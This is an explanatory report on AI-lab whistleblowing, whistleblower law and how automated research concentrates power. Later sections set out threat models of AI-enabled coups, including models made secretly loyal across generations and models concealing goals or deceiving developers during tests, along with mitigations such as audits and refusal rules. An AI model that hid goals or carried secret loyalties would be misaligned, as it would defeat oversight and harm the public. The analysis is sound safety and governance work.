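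OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses his account, in which OpenAI told him that it was firing him rather than warning him because of a memo he had written about security. OpenAI said at the time that his security concerns were not the reason. Both cases involved contact with outsiders, and the company did not publish its evidence in either.

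On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If so, the internal warning reached executives who could have acted on it but put the release schedule first.

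#### Would the law have protected them?

The law probably doesn't protect what the three employees fired by OpenAI told outsiders. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, says California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations. Bullock adds that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, though he doesn't conclude from this that OpenAI was right to fire the three.

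They would have a better case over what they said internally. All three worked on safety, so a court might well treat them as covered employees under SB 53. The law could protect Balesni's talks with directors and executives if he was reporting a catastrophic risk, and it would then help him if he could show that those talks contributed to his dismissal. But Balesni says the company objected to his outside contacts. Wang opened an email by accident, which is not a disclosure, so Wang too would need to show that the stated reason hid a protected complaint.

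The proposed federal act would have changed little here, since it does not cover private safety groups either. British law comes closest, because it can protect a disclosure to almost anyone if the choice was reasonable in the circumstances. A tribunal would consider who received the information, and METR's expertise and existing role in the investigation would help. EU law might treat the conversations as a public disclosure, but the researchers would normally have had to go to the authorities first or show an imminent danger.

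Protecting disclosures to any safety organisation an employee chooses could put secrets at risk, because these groups are unlicensed and their security varies. But an attorney general's office may not understand a technical warning about a model's reasoning, whereas an evaluator such as METR would. A legislature could resolve this by naming a few evaluators with proper security as authorised recipients, much as British law lists regulators.

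Employees also have safer ways to speak than they did in the summer. On about the same day as the firings, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity risks from its models. State law protects employees who give information about a suspected violation to a public body conducting an investigation. A researcher who answers Bonta's questions is therefore much better protected than one who sends the same facts to Greenblatt.

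### Evidence from other industries

Frontier AI has had too few whistleblowing cases to measure how well whistleblowing works there. The best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The media and industry regulators each exposed about 13%.

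Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who reveals that a company has cheated the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that rewards caused the gap, but it fits the study's broader finding that people expose fraud more often when they have good access to information or a reward for using it.

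In 82% of the cases where the whistleblower's name was public, the whistleblower alleged being fired, quitting under pressure or having their job significantly changed. That figure may overstate how common retaliation is, because people who suffer it may be more likely to become known. Survey figures vary widely. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found that 44% of employees who reported misconduct said they faced retaliation in 2017, and 79% in 2020. Actual retaliation probably didn't rise that fast, so the results may depend heavily on who answers and what they count as retaliation.

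Legal protection does not always help much in practice. The law professor Richard Moberly (2007) studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects staff of public companies who report fraud. Employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. Some of the cases were no doubt weak, but Moberly found that officials read the law narrowly and often rejected claims because the employee or the complaint fell outside its terms. SB 53 could lead to similar disputes over who is a covered employee and which risks are catastrophic.

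Internal reporting has a better record. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports from companies' internal hotlines and found that companies whose staff used the hotline more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines later. The hotline may not be the cause, since better-run companies may encourage more reports. Still, the result suggests that a developer receiving no reports should worry whether its staff trust its hotline.

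#### How far this applies to AI

Dyck and his co-authors could study only detected frauds. They later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, so employees may stay silent far more often than the exposed cases suggest.

Outsiders can also find more evidence of a fraud than of a dangerous AI project. Investors can study a company's accounts, and short sellers profit by finding errors in them. Nobody outside a developer can examine an unreleased model unless the company allows it. Employees will therefore probably make a larger share of disclosures in AI than they did in fraud, and their silence matters more. The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception because it had an outside victim, but a model that deceives its developer during an internal test leaves no evidence the public can find.

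Whistleblower rewards would be harder to copy. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers out of money the government recovers, so there is nothing to share when a danger has not yet caused harm. Even where SB 53 allows a fine, the maximum is $1 million. If California paid informants up to 30% of that, as the SEC does with large penalties for securities violations, the most anyone could receive would be $300,000. A researcher with $4 million of unvested shares would still lose far more by being fired. But a sought-after AI researcher who loses a job can find another more easily than most hospital accountants can, at least if rival developers are willing to hire someone who has exposed an employer.

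Securities law may offer a stronger route. Anthropic became a public company in November, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now covers its staff, as it already covered Google's and Meta's. If one of these companies seriously misled investors about the safety of its models, an employee could report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Staff at privately held developers can also report securities violations to the SEC. But the law protects reports that a company has deceived its shareholders, which it has not done if it openly tells them its models may be catastrophic.

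## How automated research changes the balance of power

Petitions, strikes, resignations and disclosures can change an employer's decision because the employer needs people to carry it out, and because those people see what the employer is doing. When AI does the work instead, the employer depends less on people, and fewer of them see what it is doing. This applies to governments and armies as well as companies.

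### Why leaders have needed cooperation

A ruler who wants to crush opposition needs police, soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive.

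A developer's executives have depended on its researchers. As AI does more of the researchers' work, their leaving would set the company back less, so executives have less reason to give in when researchers threaten to resign. Fewer people also know what the company is doing. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. With 200 people, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten people it is about 10%, and executives can pick those ten for their loyalty.

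When AI systems do the research, the labour comes from chips, so power shifts towards whoever decides what the chips run. Compute is also easier to redirect than researchers, who may be unwilling to change projects. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

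### How much research AI now does

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Until June, AI agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. The median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

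Hours of agent work are a poor guide to progress, since an agent can spend a day on something useless. METR, an independent evaluator, looked at results instead. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

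METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year. But the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, according to Globaia's summary of the findings. Anthropic likewise reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates more and more of its development to AI but does not yet have a model that can build its own successor.

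#### The TasteVal experiment

AI help with coding would not by itself make senior researchers replaceable, because someone still has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill separately from coding. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, whose details Jaffe and Sherburn kept secret so that developers could not train models on them. In a sample task that was not part of the test, the researcher chooses 500 million fragments of text from a messy pool of 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

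The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but cannot run code. A second AI, the same one in every attempt, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them tried each task, and the best expert attempt became the standard for comparison.

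The main measure is the model's multiplier, which is the amount of computing the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the amount the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of computing and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

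Models' ability to reach a better final result has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The tasks are also tidier than real research, because the researcher can check progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant.

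They also looked for original ideas, but every component of the 540 model submissions they classified already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the result may reflect the limits of 40 hours on one chip as much as a weakness of the models.

### Work that still depends on scarce people

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it does not test the ability to choose one. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the company's agents produce. The agents also needed human intervention at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

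People are also better at telling whether a result is real. The strongest experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

The people who do the tasks that AI has not automated may gain leverage for a while. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team can at most double its speed, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before. Anyone who can delay that half can delay the whole project. Engineers who mostly write code become easier to replace, so petitions by hundreds of them would lose force earlier than a threat by the few people who choose the experiments.

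Researchers' leverage could then fall suddenly. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an economic model of when AI research becomes self-sustaining, meaning that each improvement in AI speeds up the next without extra chips. If AI directs every experiment and the developer spends nothing on human researchers, research becomes self-sustaining under most of the model's plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still goes to people, far fewer of those assumptions lead to that result. They call this a naive extrapolation, since nobody knows whether results from one chip carry over to a frontier developer. But it suggests the last few tasks that need humans could matter a great deal until AI can do those too.

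### How a small group could seize power

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies, each working around the clock.

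They describe three ways in which such AI would make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person's orders. Competition with other armed forces could lead the military to adopt these systems before anyone has built adequate safeguards.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive tells the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the models run military systems and can act.
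- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable models to themselves, and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan an ordinary political takeover.

Seizing power might not require control of a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Of these dangers, AI models with secret loyalties depend most directly on the automation of research. While people write the training code and examine the data, an executive who wants a model to be secretly loyal has to recruit some of them or hide the plan from all of them. Automating that work could remove this obstacle. Researchers have shown that a model can conceal a goal until it has a chance to act on it, but nobody has shown that a loyalty would survive several generations of retraining and outside testing. The first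 danger, obedient AI systems, doesn't require secrecy, since a head of state could install them openly and call them efficient.

Davidson and colleagues think the danger of someone using AI to seize power exists in both democracies and autocracies, and that it remains even if several companies have similar models. The danger does not depend on AI developing aims of its own, because a person attempting this would need a model that reliably follows instructions. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

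#### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, the research organisation that produced the coup study, published a set of probabilities in its newsletter in November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there were only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the risk would be about 12%, plus any risk in worlds where either fails.

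Most of this risk involves heads of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy builds better AI than any democracy has. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, because the government can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These numbers have wide ranges. To produce them, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model makes the reasoning easier to inspect but adds little evidence, and there is no record of similar events to check such forecasts against. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the 23%. It also points to a limit on researchers' influence, since staff at an American developer might obstruct an alliance between their employer and a president but have no influence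 over an autocracy that builds its own models.

### What else could restrain a leader

In a smaller workforce, each insider knows more and is harder to replace, but this may not make up for having fewer insiders. In the earlier example, each of the ten people would need an 18% chance of exposing the project to match the protection that 200 people provided at 1% each. A leader who can choose the ten will try to avoid anyone that likely to expose it.

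Governments are still far stronger than any developer. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models with a single order. Governments' power over developers may weaken if they come to rely on the companies they regulate. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that every country's military could eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI. A government that dependent could hardly shut down its main supplier. Government power over companies also does not protect against a head of government who misuses it, and nonplus thinks most of the danger comes from such misuse.

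AI companies limit one another's power as long as their leads stay short, as they are now, because a company that tried to dominate the others would face models nearly as good as its own. Automated research could widen those leads. To limit a leading developer, rivals also have to know how capable its models are, and they may get little warning if it keeps its best model for internal use.

### Models that refuse orders

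If AI replaces the soldier or engineer who might have refused an order, developers could train the AI to refuse it too. Commercial models already refuse some research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn scored them on the other seven.

Soldiers decide individually whether to refuse an order, but copies of one model will mostly make the same decision. If the model is successfully trained to refuse, a commander cannot find a more willing copy. However, all the copies will comply if that training fails or someone retrains the model.

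At present the developer decides what its models refuse. Staff draft the rules, researchers train the model to follow them, and executives make the final decision. Large customers can press for exceptions, as the Pentagon did when it sought a model with low refusal rates. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose model may decline tasks the Pentagon considers essential. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. But Anthropic can rewrite that rule, and it has said that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

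An executive who controls the weights could also have a version trained without the rule. Today that takes skilled people, and one of them might object. Davidson and colleagues therefore want research models to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties or get around security, and security that holds even against senior executives. Without these measures, the rule would not restrain the people most able to stage a coup.

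The rule is also hard to write. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI should follow the law, but in a constitutional crisis two officials may each claim to be the lawful authority. A model that obeys whoever signs the order is no safeguard, but letting the model decide which government is legitimate gives it a great deal of power, and it could disable a country's defences if it judged wrongly. A narrower list of forbidden acts, such as hiding a loyalty or disabling an audit log, would be easier to test and would depend less on the model's political judgement.

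### Safeguards that could outlast staff leverage

Davidson and colleagues think protections must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and admit that a powerful leader might remove many of them while seizing power. Researchers who still have bargaining power could use it to demand measures that will remain effective after they lose it.

#### Binding contract terms

Davidson and colleagues propose that government contracts include rules against helping with coups. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power.

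Such a term binds the government only if it creates a real obligation, which Google's reported wording apparently does not. Someone outside the chain of command must also be able to detect a breach. On a classified network, that could be a cleared inspector with access to the usage records and the right to report to Congress. Filters that the developer controls would also help. A developer that was alone in insisting on all this would risk the treatment Anthropic received, so either Congress would have to require the terms or several developers would have to insist on them together.

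#### Auditors with inside access

METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of the staff and access an inside audit requires. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

An auditor with this access can disagree with the company in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

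However, Anthropic kept considerable control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot judge it. A law could give auditors a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw and require them to send an unredacted report to a regulator. The commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September does neither. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

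A search for secret loyalties would need deeper access than a study of research speed. Auditors would have to examine the training data and code as well as the model, and confirm that the model they tested is the one the customer runs. They would probably need AI to help read the data and code, preferably a model from a different developer, since a compromised model could hide the same loyalty in its successor.

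#### Published rules for model behaviour

Published rules let outsiders compare what a model does with what its developer promised. To guard against a coup, the rules would have to cover the models that staff use internally and the versions sold to armed forces, because a plotter would want those. The developer would also have to announce changes to the rules before they took effect and let several independent groups test whether the model follows the rules. A company could keep operational details of a military version secret while publishing the orders that every version must refuse.

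OpenAI wants the law to make developers report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. If those reports included how much of the research still needs people, staff could also judge how much longer a threat to stop work would have any effect.
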